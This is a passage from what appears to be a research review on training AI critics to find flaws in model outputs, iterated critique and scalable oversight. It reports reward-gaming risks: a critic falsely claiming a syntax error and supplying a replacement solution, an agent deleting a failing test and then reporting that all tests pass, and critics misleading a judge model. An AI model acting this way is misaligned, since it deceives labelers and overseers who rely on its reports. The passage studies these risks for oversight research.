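| Critique by the untrained model, which saw the test results | 11.76 | 3.88 | 0.00 |
| Critic after the first stage | 8.36 | 3.52 | 3.03 |
| Critic after reinforcement learning | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 |
| The same critic, five rounds | 16.24 | 9.21 | 0.85 |

After reinforcement learning, the critic was as useful without test results as the untrained model was with them. Its critiques broke far fewer correct programs than they had after the first stage of training, which accounts for nearly two-thirds of the improvement between the two stages. With the untrained model as critic, running the loop longer made results worse. On MBPP+, a set of easier problems, five rounds of its critiques lowered the share solved from 77.8% to 76.0%, because they broke more programs than they fixed.

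The critic also helped a model that it had not trained with. GPT‑4o solved 20.6% of the CodeContests problems alone and 25.5% after five rounds with the critic. Xie and colleagues present this as evidence that a weaker critic can assist a stronger model. On LiveCodeBench, a set of newer problems, GPT‑4o solved fewer problems after one round with the trained critic (33.4%) than with the untrained one (35.4%).

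The evidence on how critiques compare with the controls is incomplete. Xie and colleagues compared critiques with fresh answers only in their simulation, and their real critic was weaker than the simulated ones. It left about 89% of correct programs correct, like the simulated strong critic, but fixed only about 5% of wrong ones, a third of the simulated weak critic's rate.

The text of the critiques probably mattered. In the paper, the critic's verdicts were nearly as good after the first stage as after reinforcement learning (F1 scores of 68.6 and 69.1), but only the second version's critiques led to many more solved problems. The size of the gain alone doesn't show that the text mattered, because a critic that only labeled answers "correct" or "incorrect" might do almost as well. If the model started again after each "incorrect" verdict, and its fresh attempts solved 4% of the problems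 it first got wrong, it would gain about 3.7 points, close to the 3.9 points that one round of critiques added.

### When the critic writes the solution

A critic rewarded for successful revisions can earn the reward without finding a flaw. For the "/safedir" function, the critic could write "This code has a syntax error. Use the following instead" and add a correct function. There is no syntax error, but if the answering model copies the function and the tests pass, the critic gets full reward.

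A labeler who reads this critique learns nothing true about the first program. The loop also loses its purpose, because a critic that is no more capable than the answering model only adds another attempt at the problem, and the developer could have asked a more capable critic to solve the problem directly.

Xie and colleagues told their critic not to provide direct solutions, but the reward didn't enforce this. Nobody seems to have published how often critics trained this way give the solution away. One of their sample critiques comes close to doing so. The problem is to count the substrings of a string of 0s and 1s that contain at most k zeros or at most k ones. The first program added the number of substrings with at most k zeros to the number with at most k ones, so it counted substrings that meet both conditions twice. For the string "10" with k = 1, it returns 6 instead of 3.

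The critique mentions the overlap but also wrongly claims that the program fails to consider every substring. It then recommends going through all substrings with nested loops, counting the 0s and 1s in each, and keeping those where either count is at most k. This describes a complete solution, so a model can implement it without identifying what was wrong with the first program. The critique doesn't mention the shorter fix, which is to subtract the substrings counted twice.

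The nested loops are also much slower than the original method. After revision with the trained critic, 16.6% of programs on LiveCodeBench ran out of time, up from 10.5% before, although more programs passed overall. The revised programs also had an average similarity to the originals of only 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.48 after the untrained model's critiques. Xie and colleagues think this is because the trained critic recommends major changes when needed, but it could also be because the critic often proposes a new solution.

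A ban on giving away the solution would be hard to define, because describing a flaw often reveals how to fix it. In another sample, a program is supposed to check whether every odd position in a list holds an odd number, but it also requires every even position to hold an even number. Explaining that mistake tells the model to remove the extra requirement.

Developers could test for the problem by asking the critic to solve the same tasks alone. If its success rate has risen as much as that of the revisions, the training has probably produced a solver that presents its solutions as critiques. *Critique-RL* describes a partial safeguard, which is to reward the critic for a correct verdict on the first answer as well as for a successful revision. But a critic can still earn both rewards by correctly judging that a program is wrong and then writing a correct one.

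### Why a fixed critic goes stale

Xie and colleagues kept the answering model fixed while the critic learned. If the answering model is also learning, its mistakes change. For example, an agent that shops on a simulated website may fail at first because it misuses the search page, and later because it overlooks one requirement on a long list. A critic trained on the early mistakes may keep giving advice the agent no longer needs.

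Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, trained a critic and an agent together to avoid this. Their method, called ECHO, repeats four steps:

1. The agent attempts a task, and an external scorer gives the attempt a score s₀.
2. The critic reads the attempt and its score and writes eight critiques.
3. The agent tries the task again once for each critique, and the scorer gives each new attempt a score s₁.
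4. GRPO updates the agent on the new attempts and the critic on its critiques.

The critic's reward for a critique is

$$r_c=\ln\frac{1-s_0+\eta}{1-s_1+\eta},\qquad \eta=0.1$$

This gives more credit for gains near the top of the scale. Raising a score from 0.10 to 0.15 earns 0.05, while raising one from 0.90 to 0.95 earns 0.29. The researchers wanted the critic to keep looking for small flaws in nearly perfect attempts.

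However, all eight critiques concern the same first attempt, and GRPO uses only the differences between their rewards, so the starting score s₀ cancels out. The critic therefore trains on how good the new attempts are, with differences between high scores counting for more. Replacing the formula with the plain difference s₁ − s₀ changes nothing on tasks that an agent either passes or fails, but it lowered the 4-billion-parameter agent's results by 3.3 and 4.3 points on the two sets of tasks with partial scores.

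The table shows scores for that agent, a version of Qwen3, on four sets of tasks.

| Training | Online shopping | Household tasks | Science experiments | Answering questions by search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without a critic | 82.4 | 87.5 | 79.1 | 33.3 |
| With a critic that doesn't learn | 83.6 | 85.8 | 68.6 | 40.3 |
| With a critic that learns too (ECHO) | 90.0 | 91.3 | 82.9 | 47.3 |

On average, agents trained with ECHO scored 7.3 points higher than with GRPO alone, or 4.9 points higher for a 7-billion-parameter agent, and training took 11% to 25% longer. On two of the four sets, the agent did worse with the fixed critic than with no critic. The researchers suspect that the agent followed advice that no longer applied.

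The fixed critic seems to have been the starting model, with no training as a critic. If so, most of these differences could come from comparing a trained critic with an untrained one. The training curves give better evidence of staleness. On the shopping tasks, the agent with the fixed critic did well early in training and fell behind later. The learning critic's advice also became more specific on these tasks. An outside model classed 62% of its critiques as general guidance early in training and 9% late in training, while the share pointing to a precise error rose from 13% to 42%.

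Li, Jiang and colleagues also ran a version of the fresh-answer control. They had the agent try again eight times without a critique and eight times with critiques, then compared the average scores. Late in training on the shopping tasks, trying again raised the score by 0.2 points without critiques and by 7.5 points with them. The critic has an advantage because it reads the first attempt's official score and the scoring rules, and users usually have no official score for a new task. The researchers don't seem to state whether the agents had a critic's help in the final tests, so these results can't show whether the agents keep the gain without a critic.

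ECHO makes it difficult for the critic to give away the solution by instructing it to offer only one or two high-level suggestions and never refer to the details of the attempt. These restrictions also make its critiques a poor example to follow for helping labelers, who need to know exactly where an error is.

### Did the model follow the critique?

A model's second answer may be better than its first for reasons unrelated to the critique. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) designed a reward to address this problem in creative writing and research reports, where no test can check the result. A judge model, gpt‑oss‑120B, reads the request, the first answer, the critique and the revision. It assesses whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the answering model followed it, whether that aspect of the answer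 improved, and whether the revision still fits the request. It then gives a single score from 1 to 10, which is the critic's reward.

A critic that pastes in a new answer should score badly on the first of these points. But, as with DeepSeek's verifier, the critic could learn to make false claims that the judge accepts. To check for quirks in this judge's scoring, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 score 800 of the revisions. It picked the same best critique as the judge for 89.5% of the requests, though the two models could share some biases.

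Of these studies, Kim and colleagues' used the most thorough controls. They had an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model revise the same first answers using different kinds of feedback. The first answers averaged 72.33 on WritingBench, a writing benchmark.

| Feedback | Change in score after revision |
|---|---|
| No critique | +0.97 |
| A generic critique | +1.01 |
| The trained critic's critique of a different answer | +0.55 |
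| Critique by gpt‑oss‑120B, with no special training | +1.49 |
| Critic with a reward for the quality of the critique alone | +1.90 |
| Critic with a reward for the quality of the revision alone | +2.11 |
| Critic with the combined reward | +2.78 |

About a third of the best critic's gain would have come from revising without any critique. The rest depended on the critique being about the answer being revised, since the critic's critiques of other answers helped less than no critique. This is clearer evidence that critiques help than the 2022 result, because it comes from a trained critic and didn't depend on picking the best of several critiques.

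Larger critics did not reliably give more useful advice. In separate tests, critiques by larger models looked better when judged on their own, but the model that received them followed them no more closely on average and improved little. Larger answering models made much better use of the same critiques. Kim and colleagues conclude that a critic should be trained for the specific model it advises. By the same reasoning, a critique that helps a model revise may not be the one that best helps a person find the error.

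### Training the answering model on its revisions

Kim and colleagues used the critiques to improve the answering model's first answers. Whenever a judge preferred a revision to the original, the two became a training pair for direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely without a separate reward model. The trained model answers without a critic, and its score on WritingBench rose from 72.33 to 75.96 after training on pairs from the best critic.

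Most of that gain didn't need a trained critic. Pairs from the untrained gpt‑oss‑120B raised the score to 75.41. Training the critic and the answering model alternately over three rounds, with the same total amount of data, raised it to 76.72. Three annotators compared answers to 50 requests and preferred the alternately trained model 36 times to 5, with 8 ties. Every version learned from revisions that followed a critique, so the experiment doesn't show how much the model would have gained from the best of the revisions it made without one.

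The same study includes a cleaner test of staleness than freezing an untrained critic. The researchers trained three critics in the same way, each for a different answering model, and used them separately to train the 8-billion-parameter model. The critic trained for that model raised its score by 3.63 points, while those trained for weaker models raised it by 2.75 and 2.29. The untrained gpt‑oss‑120B raised it by 3.08 points, so a critic adapted to a weaker model can be less useful than a general model with no training as a critic.

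Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, tested whether the gain from feedback lasts once the feedback is removed. During training, a large Qwen3 model criticized the answers of a much smaller Llama model, which was then tested without feedback. The researchers found that the obvious method, rewarding the smaller model for both its first answer and its revision, mostly taught it to use feedback well and did little to improve its first answers.

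They proposed two other methods. One trains the model to give its revised answer in response to the question alone, as if it had never received the critique. The strength of the training signal for revision i depends on how much better it is than the average first answer:

$$A_i=R(y_1^i)-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}R(y_0^j)$$

Standard GRPO would compare each revision's score with the revisions' average score. If 2 of 8 first answers are right and good critiques make all 8 revisions right, every revision scores the average, and the model learns nothing from them. But each revision scores 0.75 above the first answers' average, so using that as the baseline lets the model learn from all of them.

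The second method also trains the model to predict the critique of its answer, in the same way that a critic learns by imitation. The table gives scores for first answers without feedback. The first three rows are percentages, and the last is a rating from 1 to 10.

| Task | Before training | Reward for first answers only | Reward for first answers and revisions | Learns to give its revised answers | Also predicts critiques |
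|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles about liars | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Shortest-path puzzles | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500, competition mathematics | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| LitBench, creative writing | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

The last two columns show separate methods, each added to reinforcement learning. With either method, the gain remained without the critic. It was large on puzzles similar to those in training and small in mathematics. Little of the gain carried over with the method in the middle column, whose training doesn't aim to improve first answers, although on a third kind of puzzle that method did almost as well as the new ones (95.0%, compared with 97.6% and 97.8%).

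The text of the critiques mattered here, since the first method did much worse when the researchers replaced each critique with a sentence saying whether the answer was correct. But the critic was a far stronger model than the one in training, and some of the gain may be knowledge that its critiques passed on. A critique that contains the solution is less of a problem in this setting, since the developer wants the model to learn the solution. Training on such critiques then amounts to ordinary training on a stronger model's answers, which isn't always better. In tests by Li, Jiang and colleagues, a method that trained the agent on a teacher's correct solutions averaged 65.2, while GRPO without a critic averaged 70.6.

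### Training the answering model to critique

A model can also train on critiques without revising anything. *Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes models trained to write GPT‑4o's critiques of flawed solutions instead of correct solutions. At test time, they solved problems without writing critiques. They beat models trained by ordinary fine-tuning by 4% to 10% on six mathematics tests, and matched a model whose reinforcement learning had used 140 times as much computing. The critiques probably helped because they contain a good deal of correct mathematics, since GPT‑4o often has to work out the correct step to explain why a step fails.

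Wang and colleagues trained a reasoning model on its own filtered critiques, then gave it one chance to correct its answers. On a 2024 set of competition problems, it solved 23.3% at first and 33.3% after the correction. It fixed wrong answers on 13.3% of the problems and made correct answers wrong on 3.3%. When the training critiques came from the stronger DeepSeek‑R1, the model also started at 23.3% but reached 40.0%. The percentages match whole numbers out of 30 problems, so the first model went from 7 correct answers to 10 and the second from 7 to 12. A difference of two problems is too small to show that the stronger model's critiques were better.

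Yang and colleagues, who trained one model to both solve and critique, found that training on critiquing alone improved solving. Their 7-billion-parameter model solved 41.6% of the test problems before reinforcement learning and 48.3% after training only to judge solutions. Training only to solve produced more than twice that gain, and joint training did better still. On the two smaller models, joint training beat training on solving alone by 2.2 and 2.8 points.

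The model answers without a critic in all of these tests, so the model itself improved. But although joint training and training on solving alone used the same questions, joint training used more computing because the model wrote critiques as well as solutions at each step. A model trained on solving alone might have closed part of the gap if it had used the extra computing to write more solutions.

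## Can critics keep up as the models they check improve?

Better language models make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes they still make are usually harder to find. Critics improve as well, because developers build them from the same models. Critics keep up if they get better at finding mistakes at least as fast as the mistakes get harder to find.

Suppose an assistant gives a flawed answer 40% of the time and its critic catches half of the flaws. A newer assistant gives a flawed answer only 10% of the time, but its mistakes are subtler, and its critic catches a fifth of them. The share of answers with an uncaught flaw falls from 20% to 8%, so users are better off. But labelers who rely on the critic now miss 80% of the flaws instead of 50%, so their labels do little to discourage those flaws in training.

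### Larger models, harder summaries

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues had models of five sizes summarize passages and then critique their own summaries. Labelers found nothing to criticize in fewer than 15% of the weakest models' summaries, but in more than 30% of the strongest models'. Even among summaries in which labelers had found a flaw, critics were less likely to write a helpful critique if a larger model had written the summary.

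Larger models were still better at critiquing themselves. Their skill as critics grew faster than their summaries became harder to critique, whether or not the researchers left out the summaries that labelers considered flawless. On artificial tasks such as addition, the trend was similar but less consistent.

Saunders and colleagues write that they have no strong reason to think the trend is fundamental, and that it might disappear if both the writer and the critic were trained with reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning rewards an assistant for answers in which labelers find nothing wrong, so it could make flaws harder to find without making them rarer. The 2022 models had no such incentive because they were trained only to imitate people. The result also depends on labelers' judgments of which summaries were flawed. Labelers missed more than half of the planted flaws even with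 a critic's help, so the comparison probably left out the subtlest flaws.

### Bugs that span a whole project

In 2024, McAleese and colleagues described the limits of their tests of CriticGPT. The programs it checked were short, it could not open other files, and they did not investigate bugs spread over many lines. They wrote that the tests resembled the ChatGPT of the time, but not the agents they expected in the future.

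Suppose a programmer changes the "/safedir" function so that it returns nothing, instead of raising an error, when a path is outside the directory. The change looks harmless, but a function in another file may go ahead if it gets no error, and a critic can't know this without finding and reading that file.

Recent critics can catch bugs that people miss, and they have improved quickly. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested them on pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. People had caught half of the bugs before accepting the change and the other half only afterwards. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 47.7% of the bugs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 caught 71.9% with its top five findings. Opus 5 caught 64.2% of the bugs that people had found only later, so people and Opus 5 together would have caught about 82% before accepting the change, provided that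 people looked just as hard when they could see the critic's findings. Both models reviewed the same bugs, so the gain shows that critics are getting better, but not whether they are keeping up with the models they check. Testing that would require each critic to review code written by a model of its own generation.

Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found much lower rates in *CR-Bench-v2*. They started from SWE-Bench, a collection of real bugs in open-source Python projects, and traced each bug to the pull request that introduced it. Whoever approved those pull requests had missed the bugs. On 174 pull requests, the best critics caught only about a third of the bugs. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer, caught 8.1%, although 78% of its comments were useful in some way.

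All four models tested found more bugs when asked to critique and revise their own reviews. The detection rate rose by 3 to 6 percentage points for GPT‑5.2, which could be due to chance, and by 7 to 13 points for the smaller GPT‑5‑mini, depending on which language model did the scoring. With this step, both models caught nearly half of the most severe bugs. These models are older than Opus 5, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies.

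Searching a whole project for bugs is harder than reviewing one change. In *PROBE* (2026), Claude Opus 5 audited five projects with 755 known bugs and reported 1,707 findings. It found 21.2% of the known bugs, and only 10.0% of its findings matched one. Some of the other findings may be real bugs that nobody has fixed, but checking them all at 10 minutes each would take a maintainer about 250 hours. The share of known bugs found, averaged over all the agents tested, ranged from about 3% on one project to over 40% on two others.

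The same trade-off appears with security flaws. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) used pairs of code versions, one with a known vulnerability and one with the fix. Claude Opus 5.5 found 73.8% of the vulnerabilities when it reviewed the code directly, and 81.5% when it used tools and instructions that Anthropic built for finding them. But in 85.3% of its direct reviews of the fixed versions, it also reported at least one flaw. Some of those may be real flaws of other kinds, but a programmer can't treat the presence of a finding as a sign of the known vulnerability.

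Every critic that reviewed the code directly missed the same 23 vulnerabilities. Anthropic's tools found six of them, but each of their reports contained 14 to 32 findings, so a labeler would have to check a long list to benefit. Codex Security, OpenAI's scanner, missed 31 vulnerabilities that GPT‑5.6 Sol had found by direct review, found only nine that direct review had missed, and cost five times as much per scan.

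### More context can make a critic worse

Trębacz and colleagues found that access to the whole codebase made OpenAI's reviewer better, but Kumar (2026) found the opposite in *SWE-PRBench*. Eight models that saw only the changed lines found 15% to 31% of the issues that human reviewers had raised on 350 pull requests. All eight did worse when Kumar added the contents of the changed files, and worse still with further code from the project.

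The difference may come from who chooses the context. Kumar gave every model a fixed bundle of text, whereas OpenAI's reviewer could search for the files it needed and run the code. *AACR-Bench* (2026) supports this explanation, as it identifies irrelevant code from automatic retrieval as a significant cause of wrong review comments. In the "/safedir" example, a critic would benefit from seeing the one file that calls the function, but fifty unrelated files could distract it.

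Figures for long agent runs are much harder to find. An agent might delete a failing test early on and report, hours later, that all tests pass. The final code may look fine, so the critic would have to notice the deletion among hundreds of steps. OpenHands uses a critic model that scores how likely a run in progress is to succeed. A low score can stop the run or make the agent try again, which saves human reviewers from reading a broken attempt. But the score doesn't identify a flaw for them to check, and a run that cheats on its tests could still score well.

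### How much does reading again find?

A critic can also read the same answer several times. McAleese and colleagues suspected that their critic failed to help labelers with contest problems partly because it had only one attempt at each solution. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (November 2026), Dong measured how many flaws repeated reading finds and how many false alarms it adds.

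Dong had Claude Haiku 4.5 write two solutions to each of 540 short Python problems. Of these programs, 110 passed the tests the model could see but failed hidden ones, and counted as faulty. Another 910 passed both and counted as correct. The critics, which never saw the hidden tests, read all the faulty programs and 150 of the correct ones. A program counted as flagged if, in at least one reading, a critic reported a problem serious enough to block it.

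The last column below applies the measured rates to all 1,020 programs.

| Critic | Faulty programs flagged | Correct programs flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT‑5.6 Terra, 8 readings | 30.0% | 16.0% | 18% |
| GPT‑6 Astra, 4 readings | 32.7% | 10.7% | 27% |
| Three models, 20 readings in total | 48.2% | 36.0% | 14% |

One reading by GPT‑5.6 Terra flagged 10.7% of the faulty programs. If every faulty program had the same chance of being flagged at each reading, eight readings would flag

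$$1-(1-0.107)^8\approx 60\%$$

They flagged half of that. The model must notice some bugs fairly often and others almost never, so further readings mostly find the same bugs again. The eighth reading still added 1.9 points, and Dong concludes that returns diminish but don't plateau. Pooling three models found more bugs but also flagged more than a third of the correct programs.

Changing the critic's instructions had as large an effect as a second reading. Adding a sentence that told the critic to look for what the visible tests don't cover raised the share of faulty programs it flagged by 30.9 percentage points, but it also raised the share of correct programs it flagged by 20.7 points. A detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without the corresponding false-alarm rate.

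Some of the missed bugs were probably impossible to find. Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list, and the description doesn't mention empty lists. If a hidden test requires 0 for an empty list, a program that raises an error counts as faulty, but a critic can't know that. The three models never flagged 57 of the faulty programs, and two AI raters judged that the task descriptions for 44 of these did not settle what the hidden tests required. One of the raters was the agent that had run the study, and no person checked the ratings. If the ratings are right, the critics caught a larger share of the findable bugs than the table suggests.

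### Does a critic miss what the writer missed?

A model that doesn't recognize a bug won't find it by rereading, which is a particular risk when the model wrote the code itself. Dong tested this with CrossAudit, a system that normally doesn't let a model check work by a model from the same company.

GPT‑5.6 Terra, a critic from another company, flagged far more of Haiku's faulty programs than Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than Haiku from the same company. Much of the gap arose because Sonnet was much less willing to call a problem serious. Over eight readings, Sonnet flagged only about 4% of the faulty programs, 26.4 points fewer than Terra, and only 3.3% of the correct ones. When Dong counted every reported problem, however minor, Sonnet had reported one in 59.1% of the faulty programs and 34.0% of the correct ones, compared with 34.5% and 19.3% for Terra. Sonnet's settings also made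 its eight readings nearly identical, so it gained little from repetition.

A second experiment allows a fairer comparison because two of its false-alarm rates happen to be close. The critics reviewed programs that Haiku had written for steps in scientific research problems. In a single reading, GPT‑5.6 Terra flagged 61.7% of the faulty programs and 19.8% of the correct ones. Haiku, reviewing its own programs eight times, flagged about 26% of the faulty ones and 18.0% of the correct ones. Haiku may have missed more because the programs were its own, but it is also a small model and may be a worse critic of anyone's code. Researchers could test this by having two equally capable models each review code by both, then checking whether each misses more flaws in its own.

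The evidence on whether critics can keep up is mixed. Shi and colleagues found that the errors of models from two companies were more alike than those of a model and a person, so using a critic from a different company may remove only some of the shared blind spots. At OpenAI, programmers acted on Codex's comments only slightly less often when Codex had also written the code, but that rate doesn't count the bugs Codex missed both when writing and when reviewing.

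A program that checks facts mechanically misses different errors than a model does. Dong created 74 faulty reports of scientific results. In 49 of them, the report, the results file and the log disagreed, and a program that traced each number to its source flagged every one. In the other 25, the same wrong number appeared in all three, and the program flagged none. GPT‑5.6 Terra flagged 23 of those 25, usually by working out the result from the code. In one case it calculated a value of 1 where the report gave 1,000. Two of its 23 objections rested on wrong calculations. The model also flagged 12 of 74 sound reports, although 8 of those objections were about real defects in Dong's materials.

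The most capable model can only be critiqued by itself or by weaker models. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* describes a way to train a strong model on critiques from a weaker one. The strong model revises each of its answers after reading the critique, and the critique stays in the training data only if the revision is correct and the critique meets written criteria. The criteria are needed because a strong model can reach a correct answer even after a vague or irrelevant critique. But this filter requires questions with known answers, so it can't be used where people most need a critic's help, on questions nobody knows the answer to.

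### Critiquing the critiques

If a critique becomes too hard for a person to judge, another critic could critique it. McAleese and colleagues describe their critic as only the first step of recursive reward modeling, a 2018 proposal to train models that help people evaluate other models. They did not know when a second step would become worthwhile, or whether critiques would work for this purpose.

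*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* tested whether each further level of critique is easier to judge. The researchers gave 32 graduates multiple-choice questions from Chinese exams, 64 for each subject. Some people answered the questions. Others read two of those answers, wrote a critique comparing them and gave their own answer. People at the next level read the answers and two such critiques, and people at the level after that also read two critiques of the critiques.

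Accuracy rose at every level, from 66.3% to 82.5%, 90.6% and 93.8% in mathematics, and from 49.1% to 58.1%, 60.9% and 67.2% in English reading. People also became more confident. They took less time in English, but about the same time in mathematics.

Each level builds on more work than the one before, so the researchers compared it with a majority vote that took the same total effort. A judgment at the last level takes about as much work as seven fresh answers. In mathematics, last-level judgments were 7.8 percentage points more accurate than a vote among seven fresh answers, but only 2.6 points (fewer than two questions out of 64) more accurate than a vote among three people at the level below. The gain from the first critique is well supported, but the gains from the later levels are small.

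The researchers then had Qwen2.5 models write the answers and critiques for questions that the models answered better than the participants did. The table gives the percentage of questions that people got right.

| Questions and model | Answering alone | Reading the model's answers | Reading its critiques | Reading its critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7 billion parameters | 43.8 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
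| Mathematics, 72 billion parameters | 43.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
| English, 7 billion parameters | 34.4 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| English, 72 billion parameters | 34.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 71.9 |

Reading the model's answers helped a lot, and reading its critiques helped further in three of the four rows. In those three rows, people were less accurate at the last level. The figures all match whole numbers out of 64, so the drops are only one, two and three questions and could be chance. Still, the results don't show the steady improvement seen in the first experiment.

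Models judging their own critiques did worse than people. In most settings, their critiques were little or no more accurate than their first answers. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the right answer 55.5% of the time after reading one right and one wrong answer. After reading two wrong answers, it was right 1.1% of the time, and further levels of critique did not help. The model mostly repeated what its earlier answers had in common, so its critiques could not expose a mistake that it made consistently. These were small models from 2024, and stronger ones may do better.

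Recchia and colleagues found that judging an argument can be harder than judging the work itself. Experts reached an F1 score of 0.984 when they judged whether programs were correct, but only 0.890 when they judged GPT‑4's arguments about programs. They did worst on arguments that reached the right verdict for a wrong reason. They correctly explained the fault in 26.4% of these, and the best model did so in 40.1%. The experts often disagreed about these arguments, so part of the difficulty may be deciding what counts as the fault.

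The two studies may differ because the writers had different goals. The exam participants all wanted to find the right answer, whereas GPT‑4 had to argue for an assigned side, even when that side was wrong. A critic rewarded for convincing people is closer to GPT‑4's position. If such critics write the critiques at every level, the person at the top may face a harder judgment than someone who checked the program directly.
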